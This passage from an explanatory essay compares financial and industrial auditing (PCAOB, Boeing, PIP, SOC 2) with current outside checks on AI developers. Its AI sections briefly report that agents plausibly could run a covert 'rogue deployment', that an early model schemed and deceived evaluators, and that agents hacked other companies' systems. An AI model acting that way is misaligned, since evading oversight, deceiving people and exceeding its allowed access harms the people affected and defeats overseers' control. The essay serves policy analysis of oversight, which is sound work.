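The PCAOB's political position makes the question harder to settle. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it as part of a larger bill, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51 the year before, and that its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million. Its budget fell by 9.4% in 2026, and it has approved a further cut to $350 million for 2027, which the SEC still has to confirm. In August it announced plans to close the office that represents investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

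The PCAOB will concentrate enforcement over the next five years on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage, according to *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026). That saves money, but an auditor who skips half the tests causes no damage if the client happens to be honest. If such auditors go unpunished, others learn that skipping tests is usually safe.

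Logothetis also wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audits and more on firms' quality-control systems. CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections* quotes the argument that reviewing a limited set of audits "does not provide a complete view" of a firm's system. This is true, and fixing a system could improve thousands of audits. But a good procedure doesn't guarantee a good audit, just as ISO 9001 certification doesn't guarantee a good product. Quality-control criticisms are also the findings that the law keeps private at first, so the change could reduce what the public learns even if it helps inspectors. The board has also proposed dropping a rule that would have required the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate these systems, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

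The PCAOB also faces lawsuits over whether its disciplinary system is constitutional. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that people have a right to a jury trial when the SEC seeks to fine them for fraud. Thomson Reuters' *After Jarkesy, Three Auditor Suits Test the PCAOB's Enforcement Powers* explains that critics want to extend this ruling to the PCAOB, whose hearing officers also work without a jury. The Trump administration was still defending the board in court in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Defends Audit Board That Survived GOP Elimination Bid* (2025). King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026) reports that an appeals court ruled in one of the cases in June 2026, but only on whether the accountant who brought it could stay anonymous. If the PCAOB loses, it might keep its inspectors, but punishing the violations they find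 would be slower and more expensive.

### The accreditation chain

In many countries, a national accreditation body oversees the certifiers that visit factories. These bodies, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, assess certifiers and testing laboratories against international standards. Their assessors read a certifier's files, check that its auditors are qualified and watch some of them carry out audits.

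Accreditors then assess each other. A team from other countries' accreditors visits each one, and those that pass sign an agreement to treat one another's accreditations as equivalent. A German buyer can therefore trust a certificate from a Vietnamese factory without knowing anything about Vietnamese certifiers. The two international associations that ran these agreements merged at the start of 2026 to form the Global Accreditation Cooperation.

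European Union law allows each member state only one national accreditation body and forbids it from making a profit or competing with those of other member states. This stops certifiers from shopping for a lenient accreditor the way companies can shop for a lenient certifier. But in many fields a certifier can operate without accreditation, and its certificates may seem just as official to a buyer who doesn't know which accreditation symbol to look for.

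Each step up the chain is further removed from the factory. If a certifier carries out 10,000 audits a year and the accreditor watches 20 of them, each audit has a 1 in 500 chance of being watched, and auditors are probably more careful than usual when an assessor is present. Accreditors depend on fees from the certifiers they assess, and are themselves evaluated by peers who know they will be evaluated in turn. Accreditors also tend to publish the names of approved certifiers but not the faults they found, so customers can't tell a strict certifier from one that barely passed.

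### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new aircraft design before American airlines can fly it, but the agency lets some of the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking on its behalf. The manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best, and the FAA would struggle to hire enough specialists to replace them. In the ISO/IEC standard's terms, however, this is a first-party check.

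Boeing's 737 MAX had software that pushed the plane's nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. Bad sensor readings triggered it repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the approval process and published its final report in 2020. It found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and had judged that this could be catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about the test and didn't tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

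People with the necessary expertise had found a serious warning sign, but it didn't reach the regulator. In 2021 Boeing also admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines and victims' families. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots.

Congress kept the system of delegation but changed it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and the law protects them from interference by their managers. These employees still depend on Boeing for their salaries and promotions. The reform should help employees who want to report a problem, but the FAA also needs enough expertise of its own to notice problems that nobody reports.

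### PIP's breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) secretly filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received PIP implants. Because implants are high-risk products, PIP needed approval from a notified body, and it used the German certifier TÜV Rheinland.

TÜV Rheinland reviewed the design documents and checked PIP's quality system. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, so PIP's staff had time to hide the industrial silicone. It didn't test the implants or examine PIP's purchase records. French regulators discovered the fraud in 2010 after surgeons reported an unusually high number of ruptures.

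The purchase records could have exposed it much earlier. A factory that sells 100,000 implants containing 300 grams of gel each needs 30 tonnes of gel, so invoices for only ten tonnes of the approved kind would show that something else was going into the implants. An auditor could make this comparison without medical knowledge, although a determined fraudster might forge the invoices too.

TÜV Rheinland has said that it followed the rules and that PIP deceived it. The Court of Justice of the European Union partly supported this in 2017, ruling that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. They did have to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. Someone checking TÜV Rheinland's work against the rules might have found little to criticize, because the rules allowed a weak inspection.

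The court left it to national law whether patients could claim damages, and judges disagreed. A French commercial court held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeals court reversed the decision in 2015, and France's highest court overturned that reversal in 2018. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected one patient's claim in 2017, but ruled in a different case in 2020 that patients can in principle sue a notified body for breaking its duties. European rules now require notified bodies to make an unannounced visit to the makers of such devices at least once every five years. Because these visits can still be rare, they need to include tests and checks of records, which a manufacturer can't quickly fix when inspectors arrive.

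### Delve and the SOC 2 reports

Software companies often have to show a SOC 2 report before a large customer will trust them with its data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria, which always cover security and can also cover availability, confidentiality, privacy and whether a system processes data correctly. A licensed accounting firm examines the company's controls and gives an opinion on them. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls are well designed on a given date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months.

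PCAOB inspectors don't review this work. State boards license the accountants, and the AICPA runs a program in which accounting firms review each other about every three years, much as the auditors of public companies did before 2002.

Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sold software that promised to get companies through such audits within days. In March 2026 an anonymous customer accused it of supplying near-identical reports with the auditors' conclusions already written (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*). The customer and several others had compared experiences after a spreadsheet exposed confidential audit reports. They alleged that two audit firms, which handled almost all of Delve's clients, signed the reports without properly checking them. They also said Delve's software offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never happened and created a web page listing a client's security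 measures before the client had done any work.

Delve denied the accusations, saying that it provided software and templates and that independent, licensed auditors issued the final reports. In April 2026 Delve and Y Combinator, the start-up program that had backed it, parted ways, but the split doesn't establish whether the accusations are true.

If the allegations against Delve are true, its clients had reasons for suspicion too. deepdelver, a Delve customer, says that Delve cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 during negotiations and added a second certification and 200 hours of security testing. Even if everything else had been free, the testing would have cost only $30 an hour. deepdelver's own company knowingly adopted inaccurate security policies because it didn't have time to rewrite them, and says its misleading security page helped it win business. A company that needs a report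 to close a sale may not want to know how the auditor produced it. The buyers who rely on the report would, but they didn't choose the auditor and usually see only the finished document.

The AICPA is revising the standards. In October 2026 it proposed an update of the criteria that auditors apply, with comments open until January 15, 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). In November it proposed changes to the criteria for describing a company's systems in the report (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). Clearer criteria would help honest auditors and their readers, but would do little about an auditor who signs reports without examining the evidence. A reviewer who picks a few reports at random and asks to see the original evidence is more likely to catch that auditor.

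### Who can sue an auditor?

Lawsuits can punish bad audits that inspectors miss, but courts limit who can sue. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender had relied on accounts that an auditor had wrongly approved. New York's highest court held that the lender could sue the auditor for fraud but not for ordinary negligence. The judge, Benjamin Cardozo, feared that auditors would otherwise owe unlimited sums to unlimited numbers of people. Britain's highest court ruled similarly in *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990) that auditors generally owe no duty of care to investors who use the accounts to decide whether to buy shares.

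The client itself usually has a stronger claim. After Colonial Bank collapsed in 2009, the US government's deposit insurer took over the bank's legal claims and sued PwC for failing to detect a huge fraud. A judge awarded $625 million in 2018, and PwC settled for $335 million the next year.

The best level of liability is hard to determine. An auditor who earns $1 million from a client and could owe its investors $5 billion may refuse any client that looks risky, including the honest young companies that most need an audit. But if investors can never sue, the auditor bears little of the harm from a careless audit. One compromise is to cap liability at a multiple of the audit fee, high enough that careful work is still cheaper than careless work. Caps make less sense for physical harm, because a patient with a ruptured implant can't spread the risk across a portfolio as an investor can.

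### Too few to close

Closing an audit firm is the harshest penalty, but it has become hard to use because the Big Four audit about 80% of the value of the American stock market. There were five such firms until Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002. In 2005, KPMG admitted to helping wealthy clients evade taxes. Prosecutors could have charged the firm, but that might have destroyed it, as the Enron case destroyed Andersen. They instead agreed to defer prosecution if KPMG paid $456 million and accepted outside monitoring.

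Losing one of the Big Four audit firms would leave some companies with almost no choice of auditor. A large bank that buys consulting from one of the remaining three and has a business partnership with another might find that only the third is independent enough to audit it.

The audit firms know this, which weakens the threat. Suppose a firm can save $10 million by doing less thorough audits, with a 5% chance of being caught. If the penalty is closure and the business is worth $2 billion, the expected cost is $100 million, ten times the saving. If the worst realistic penalty is a $50 million fine, the expected cost is $2.5 million, which is less than the firm saves.

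Regulators can use penalties that hurt a firm without closing it. In 2023, after EY failed to uncover the fraud at the payments company Wirecard, Germany's audit regulator fined it €500,000 and barred it from taking on new listed audit clients for two years. EY could keep its existing clients, so the ban didn't leave them without an auditor. Regulators can also ban the partners responsible, who can't expect to be spared because the market depends on them.

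More competition among large firms would make closure a more believable threat, but that competition would take time to build. Inspectors found deficiencies in about a third of the audits they examined at each of the two nearest challengers in the United States, BDO and Grant Thornton.

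## Who audits AI companies today?

As of December 2026, nobody gives AI companies a yearly opinion like the one a financial auditor gives on a company's accounts, and no inspector like the PCAOB checks the people who examine them. Evaluators test what models can do, certifiers look at procedures, and a few laws require companies to publish information about their safety work. Six large companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

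### Testing the models

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has come closest to auditing the leading developers. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models. METR could read the models' raw chains of thought, the unedited text a model produces while working through a problem. The companies also gave it private information, such as how they were using their models internally.

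METR's *Progress Report* (2026) examines whether AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision, might deliberately cause harm inside the companies that built them. It concludes that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge. This is a judgment about what could happen with the models of February and March 2026. Like an audit opinion, it doesn't cover anything the companies have built since.

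According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve which nonpublic evidence METR released. A company could use that power to hide an embarrassing result. To guard against this, METR stated publicly that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had not withheld anything important to its conclusions. Readers can't see the withheld evidence, so they have to rely on METR's judgment of whether it matters.

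METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But companies do give it access to their models and free use of them, which it also needs for its research, and a company that disliked a report could stop cooperating. METR can test a publicly available model without the developer's help, as it did with two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, but it can't examine a company's internal models that way.

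Apollo Research, based in London, specializes in testing whether models deceive people. In 2025 it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised the company not to release it, because the model was unusually willing to scheme and deceive. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card, a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. It released a later version after concluding that it had largely fixed the problem. Anthropic itself decided whether to publish the advice and whether it had fixed the problem well enough. Developers rarely disclose in system cards what, if anything, they paid Apollo.

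Two government bodies also test models before release. Taxpayers fund both, and developers take part voluntarily. The UK AI Security Institute tests whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and how easily users can bypass the models' safeguards. It is not a regulator and doesn't declare any model safe. It gives developers detailed results and publishes some findings, often as trends across unnamed models.

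In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attack combining them worked about half the time and could have let someone impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. Private cooperation suits a case like this because the company wants the flaws fixed and early publication would help attackers. It is less clear what a company would do about a flaw that took six months to fix and delayed a profitable launch.

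In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that gives federal officials up to a month before release to examine the most advanced models for national security risks. Developers can choose whether to take part (Newsday, 2026). The terms were still confidential in September, when advocates asked the president to publish them (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without the terms, a customer can't tell what a model has to do to pass, or whether failing has any consequences.

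Competitors can also test each other's models. Anthropic and OpenAI did this with their public models in 2025, and they nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models in 2026, according to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A rival has the expertise to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them, but it may exaggerate what it finds, or test leniently in the hope of receiving the same treatment.

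### What may employees tell an evaluator?

Evaluators depend on a company's staff to explain how the company works in practice. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press (2026) reports both OpenAI's side and the researchers' in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

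The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said that the problem, as it was explained to him, was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can cooperate with an evaluator and still have good reasons to keep some information from it, while an employee may honestly believe the evaluator needs it. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had allowed them to share.

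Whoever is right, other employees may now be more cautious with evaluators. That could make problems harder to find if AI companies resemble the employers in the ACFE's fraud survey, where tips uncovered far more frauds than external auditors did. A written agreement before each evaluation could reduce this caution by listing what staff may share and naming someone to decide unclear cases. It could also let evaluators interview employees without a manager in the room.

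### Certificates for companies and agents

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the approach of ISO 9001 to AI. The standard requires a company to assess the risks of its AI systems, consider how they affect people, assign responsibility for them and correct failures. The company chooses and pays a certifier, which reads its records and interviews its staff. Anthropic obtained a certificate from Schellman, an American assessment firm, in January 2025.

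As with ISO 9001, companies set their own limits, so a developer could qualify whether it withholds any model that gives useful help with biological weapons or releases it with a filter. The public usually sees the certificate and a short description of what it covers, but not the certifier's findings. A company that falls short normally gets time to correct the problem before it loses the certificate.

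AIUC-1 is a newer certificate for AI agents, such as a program that answers customers' questions and issues refunds. It combines a review of the company's safeguards with technical tests, in which testers try to make the agent leak private data or act without permission. In October 2026, its developer AIUC and the American accountants' institute (AICPA) began offering it together with SOC 2, an examination of a company's controls over customers' data. The two organizations describe the combined offering as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

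The testers return every quarter, which matters because a developer can change an agent overnight. A fault that appears the day after a test could still go unnoticed for three months.

AIUC also arranges insurance for AI agents, so it has a reason to want accurate tests. But tests for business risks can miss other dangers. A bank might learn that its customer-service agent rarely reveals account details and still not know whether the underlying model could help someone design a virus.

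The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) presents outside checks as an addition to a company's own. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, it lists external assurance as the last of four layers, after an assessment by the people deploying the AI, a challenge from a separate internal team, and an internal audit.

| Check | Access | Who pays | What the public sees | After a bad result |
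|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's risk assessment | Internal models, raw chains of thought and some private information | METR's donors, with free model use from developers | A report, including private evidence that the companies approve | METR can publish its conclusion, and the developer decides what to do |
| Apollo Research's tests | Models before release | Terms rarely public | Usually a summary in the system card | Apollo can advise against release |
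| UK AI Security Institute | Early access that developers volunteer | UK taxpayers | Some findings, often without naming the model | Private advice, with no power to block a release |
| CAISI | Early access that developers volunteer | US taxpayers | Some findings | Private advice, with no power to block a release |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Procedures, records and staff | The company | The certificate and what it covers | Corrections, or loss of the certificate |
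| AIUC-1 with SOC 2 | The agent and the company's controls | The company | The certificate, while the SOC 2 report usually goes only to customers | Corrections, or no certificate |

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Public pressure had been growing. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported their agents hacking into other companies' systems, and that 73% of Americans in a September poll worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

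The two-page accord commits each company to four layers of checks, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The company must have internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and the danger that a model gets into other computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. A committee of independent directors receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

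Nothing in the accord is legally enforceable. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law later.

The original accord had no deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed to some deadlines on December 3, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force.

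| Date | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have a committee of independent directors review compliance |

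Stan points out that the auditors have no set date for finishing their work. The last commitment is also less firm than the rest, because the White House says the companies "will aim" to hold the board meeting, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The order of the dates is another problem. An auditor needs criteria fixed in advance, but the companies can hire their auditors a month before they have to set minimum standards. In January, a company could write standards that it already meets, and its auditor could then truthfully report that everything works as intended.

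The auditor's report goes to the company's directors, and the accord doesn't require anyone to publish it. Directors can demand fixes, but customers, insurers and lenders can't respond to a report they never see. The directors may also not be fully independent. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes that elect the board.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticizes the accord for not defining who is qualified to do assessments, what makes an assessor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One company might hire a firm that helped design its safety controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it leaves out the main risks. Customers could then mistake a favorable report on a few safeguards for an endorsement of the whole system.

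Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules about who may provide it. But the gap in current rules is real, and the history of financial auditing suggests that companies will use it. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial ties, transparent methods and independent review of their work. The qualifications need the most care, because a rule designed for accredited firms could exclude specialists such as METR. Desai accepts that neither technical evaluators nor traditional auditors are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

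Disclosure would be easier to agree on. Each signatory could publish its auditor's name, the systems and risks the audit covers, anything the audit leaves out, and all payments to the auditor besides the audit fee. This would let outsiders recognize an obviously weak audit, though it wouldn't guarantee a good one.

### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside tests of frontier models. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

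The Act lets developers run the tests themselves. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must have qualified independent evaluators test its model, unless the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or the company looks for suitable evaluators and can't find any.

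Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act but can show its compliance in other ways. Developers that follow the code send a detailed report on each model to the Commission's AI Office, while the public gets a summary at most. The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. METR gives the office technical help.

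Another part of the Act covers "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants. Those rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone most of them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Even then, most developers will assess their own systems, as the makers of many CE-marked products do.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers (those with yearly revenue above $500 million) to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and explain how they use outside evaluators. When they release a new model, they must summarize their risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law does not require an outside audit,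 because legislators removed a provision that would have required one every year from 2030.

A developer can therefore obey the law by reporting that no outsider tested its model. That report has some value if customers treat it as a warning, as buyers treat silence in the unravelling story. But disclosure becomes less useful if every developer can name some outside evaluator, because customers may not be able to tell a week of tests on a public model from a month of testing inside the company.

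SB 53 also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to managers with the power to act. These recipients don't include private evaluators such as METR, so an employee who takes a concern to one of them can't count on the same protection.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it, and the changes brought it close to California's law. New York's law is stricter about incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Like California's law, it doesn't require an outside audit.

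California can seek fines of up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones. A developer with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could owe the EU €300 million. For a company of that size, the bad publicity from a single state fine is a bigger threat than the fine itself.

The Trump administration has opposed a patchwork of state rules. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists a December 2025 order intended to protect AI companies from inconsistent and costly state laws. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the California and New York laws stand unless Congress or a court overrides them.

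### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. Unlike the White House accord, the city's rules define independence. An auditor can't have helped develop or use the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the tool's maker.

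The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it recommends 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it might be sued under other laws. The audit doesn't test whether the tool picks good employees, or whether it treats older or disabled applicants fairly.

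In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The investigators found audit results from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to applicants from 13.

The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software. Others may have decided that the law didn't apply to them, because it covers only tools that replace human judgment or carry more weight than any other factor in the decision. An employer can say that its recruiters treat the software's score as one factor among many, and an outsider can't easily check. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", since a missing audit could mean that an employer is breaking the law or that it has nothing to audit.

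An employer with a poor result also has a reason not to publish it, since it could help a rejected applicant's lawyer. The fine for not publishing is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of illegal use counts as a separate violation, so a full year could cost nearly $550,000, but only if the city finds out.

The city was unlikely to find out. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (New York State Comptroller, 2025) found that the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints, and that it had received only two about these tools in two years. When the comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 helpline, 75% of their calls about the tools did not reach the right department.

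The department had also looked at the websites and hiring practices of 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The staff hadn't proved that each was a violation, but the gap is too large for borderline cases to explain entirely.

Rejected applicants rarely know that software made the decision, let alone whether anyone audited it, so enforcement that relies on complaints will miss most violations. The city could instead require every large employer to declare whether it uses hiring software and what part the software plays, then check a random sample of the answers against the employers' contracts and hiring records. The declarations would make it easy to identify employers that use a covered tool but have published no audit.

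## What can AI auditing borrow from finance and industry?

The companies that signed the White House accord must hire auditors by December 31, 2026, although nobody has agreed on what an AI audit should examine or how certain its conclusions should be. Accountants have answered both questions for company accounts, and some of their answers apply to AI developers better than others.

### From company accounts to system cards

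A financial audit starts from the company's own accounts. The nearest equivalent at an AI developer is the system card, but developers have much more freedom over what goes into a system card than accounting rules allow companies in their accounts. Brundage and colleagues report that system cards vary widely and often omit how the developer ran its tests. If a developer writes that its model "rarely" helps with dangerous chemistry, an auditor can't check the claim without knowing how many requests the developer tried and what it counted as help. A claim that the model helped with 3 of 1,000 listed requests is much easier to check, because the auditor can rerun some of them.

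Safety and security measures are a closer match for internal controls. A developer may require its safety team's approval before releasing a model, and the auditor can check a sample of past releases for that approval, as with the wholesaler's payments. But a signed approval doesn't show that the safety tests were any good. AI auditors therefore also need penetration testing, a computer security method in which a company pays outsiders to try to break through its defenses.

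Financial auditors can see a company's books, and if managers withhold something important, the auditors can qualify their opinion or refuse to give one. AI evaluators see only what their contracts allow, and most get no more access than an ordinary user. Other industries have ways to share secrets safely. Before a merger, for example, a "clean team" may study confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. AI auditors could similarly work on a developer's premises or on its laptops, but they have no right to request information. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count an unjustified refusal against the developer, as financial auditors do.

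Financial auditing is also a fairly close model for publishing the results of AI audits. A financial auditor publishes a short opinion and keeps the detailed evidence private. Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full AI audit report to the company's board, and sometimes to regulators, while the company could publish a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. A company that writes its own summary can still make bad news hard to find. Financial opinions make this harder by using standard wording, so an experienced reader notices the word "qualified" at once. AI summaries would need a similarly fixed format, with the scope, the exclusions and the auditor's confidence in the same place each time.

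### Auditing the whole company

An auditor wouldn't approve a corporate group's accounts after checking only its best-run subsidiary. Brundage and colleagues argue that testing a developer's best-known model is a similar mistake, and they describe four ways in which an accurate finding about one model can give a false picture of the company:

- The company may have a riskier model elsewhere, such as an internal research version with fewer safeguards.
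- Engineers may relax a filter or give the model a new tool after the audit.
- Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. A model that refuses a harmful request might still carry it out when another program breaks the task into steps.
- A well-protected public product may run on the same model that sits, poorly protected, on the company's research servers.

They would therefore have auditors examine the company's management and computing hardware as well as its models. Hardware records could reveal what a company leaves out, as the silicone invoices could have at the breast-implant maker PIP. If a developer's chips could have done 100 units of work in a year and its logs account for only 70, the auditor should ask whether the other 30 went into an undisclosed model. Idle chips or poor record-keeping could also explain the gap.

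### Four levels of confidence

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | One system has no glaring problems, if the company's statements are true | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed models | $300,000 to $600,000 |
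| 2 (moderate) | Months | The company did what it claimed in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample, deliberate concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3 (high) | Several years | The main safety claims are very likely true, and no large training run is hidden | Extremely sophisticated deception, compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous | The claims hold even if the company is trying hard to cheat | Entirely new methods of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

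Level 1 resembles the "review" that some private companies buy instead of a full audit. Brundage and colleagues accept that it wouldn't count as an audit in some other fields. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first level 1 audits.

They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, for three reasons. An auditor would have to establish that the company had left out nothing important, which is hard when an employee can carry a model out on a USB stick. Monitoring would have to be continuous, because an engineer can switch off a safeguard in moments. The records that would prove a company's honesty also contain its trade secrets.

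Some possible solutions are simple, such as paying whistleblowers or stationing auditors inside the company, as American regulators do at the largest banks. Others need more research. "Zero-knowledge proofs", for example, let a company prove a fact about its data mathematically without revealing the data, but they take too much computing power to use on this scale. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon. They designed level 4 partly for agreements between rivals such as the United States and China, where neither side would trust the other's companies.

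A clean opinion on a company's accounts is supposed to give reasonable assurance against both fraud and honest mistakes. Below level 3 on this scale, AI auditors can't expect to catch most deliberate concealment. An AI audit possible today therefore provides less assurance than someone familiar with financial audits would expect.

### Are the model weights secure?

Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A developer's claim that its weights are secure is too vague to audit, so an auditor would first get the company to state a specific rule, such as that two people must approve before anyone copies the weights.

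At level 1, the auditor spends three weeks mostly testing the model through an online connection, which reveals almost nothing about where the company keeps the weights. To check the security claim, the auditor has to rely on written policies and a few interviews. These might expose an obvious problem, such as a policy that lists an approver who left a year ago. Otherwise, the auditor can report only that staff described the same rule as the one in the documents, and that nobody tested whether the rule works.

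At level 2, the auditor has months, can interview staff in several departments and read about past incidents, and can bring in specialists to try to steal the model's weights. Suppose the auditor finds two approvals for each of 40 past copies of the weights, and the specialists fail to steal them in a month. The auditor can report that staff followed the rule in those 40 cases and that the defenses withstood a particular kind of attack. These findings don't show that the weights are safe from a foreign intelligence agency, or from an insider who makes copies off the record.

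Sampling is also riskier here than in a financial audit. Suppose the company keeps the weights in 12 places, one of them badly protected, and the auditor inspects four at random. The auditor has a two-in-three chance of missing the badly protected place. Missing one small error among 12 invoices may hardly affect a company's profit, but a thief needs only one copy of the weights. The auditor should therefore inspect all 12 places, but at level 2 still has to trust that the company's list is complete.

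### Accrediting and inspecting the auditors

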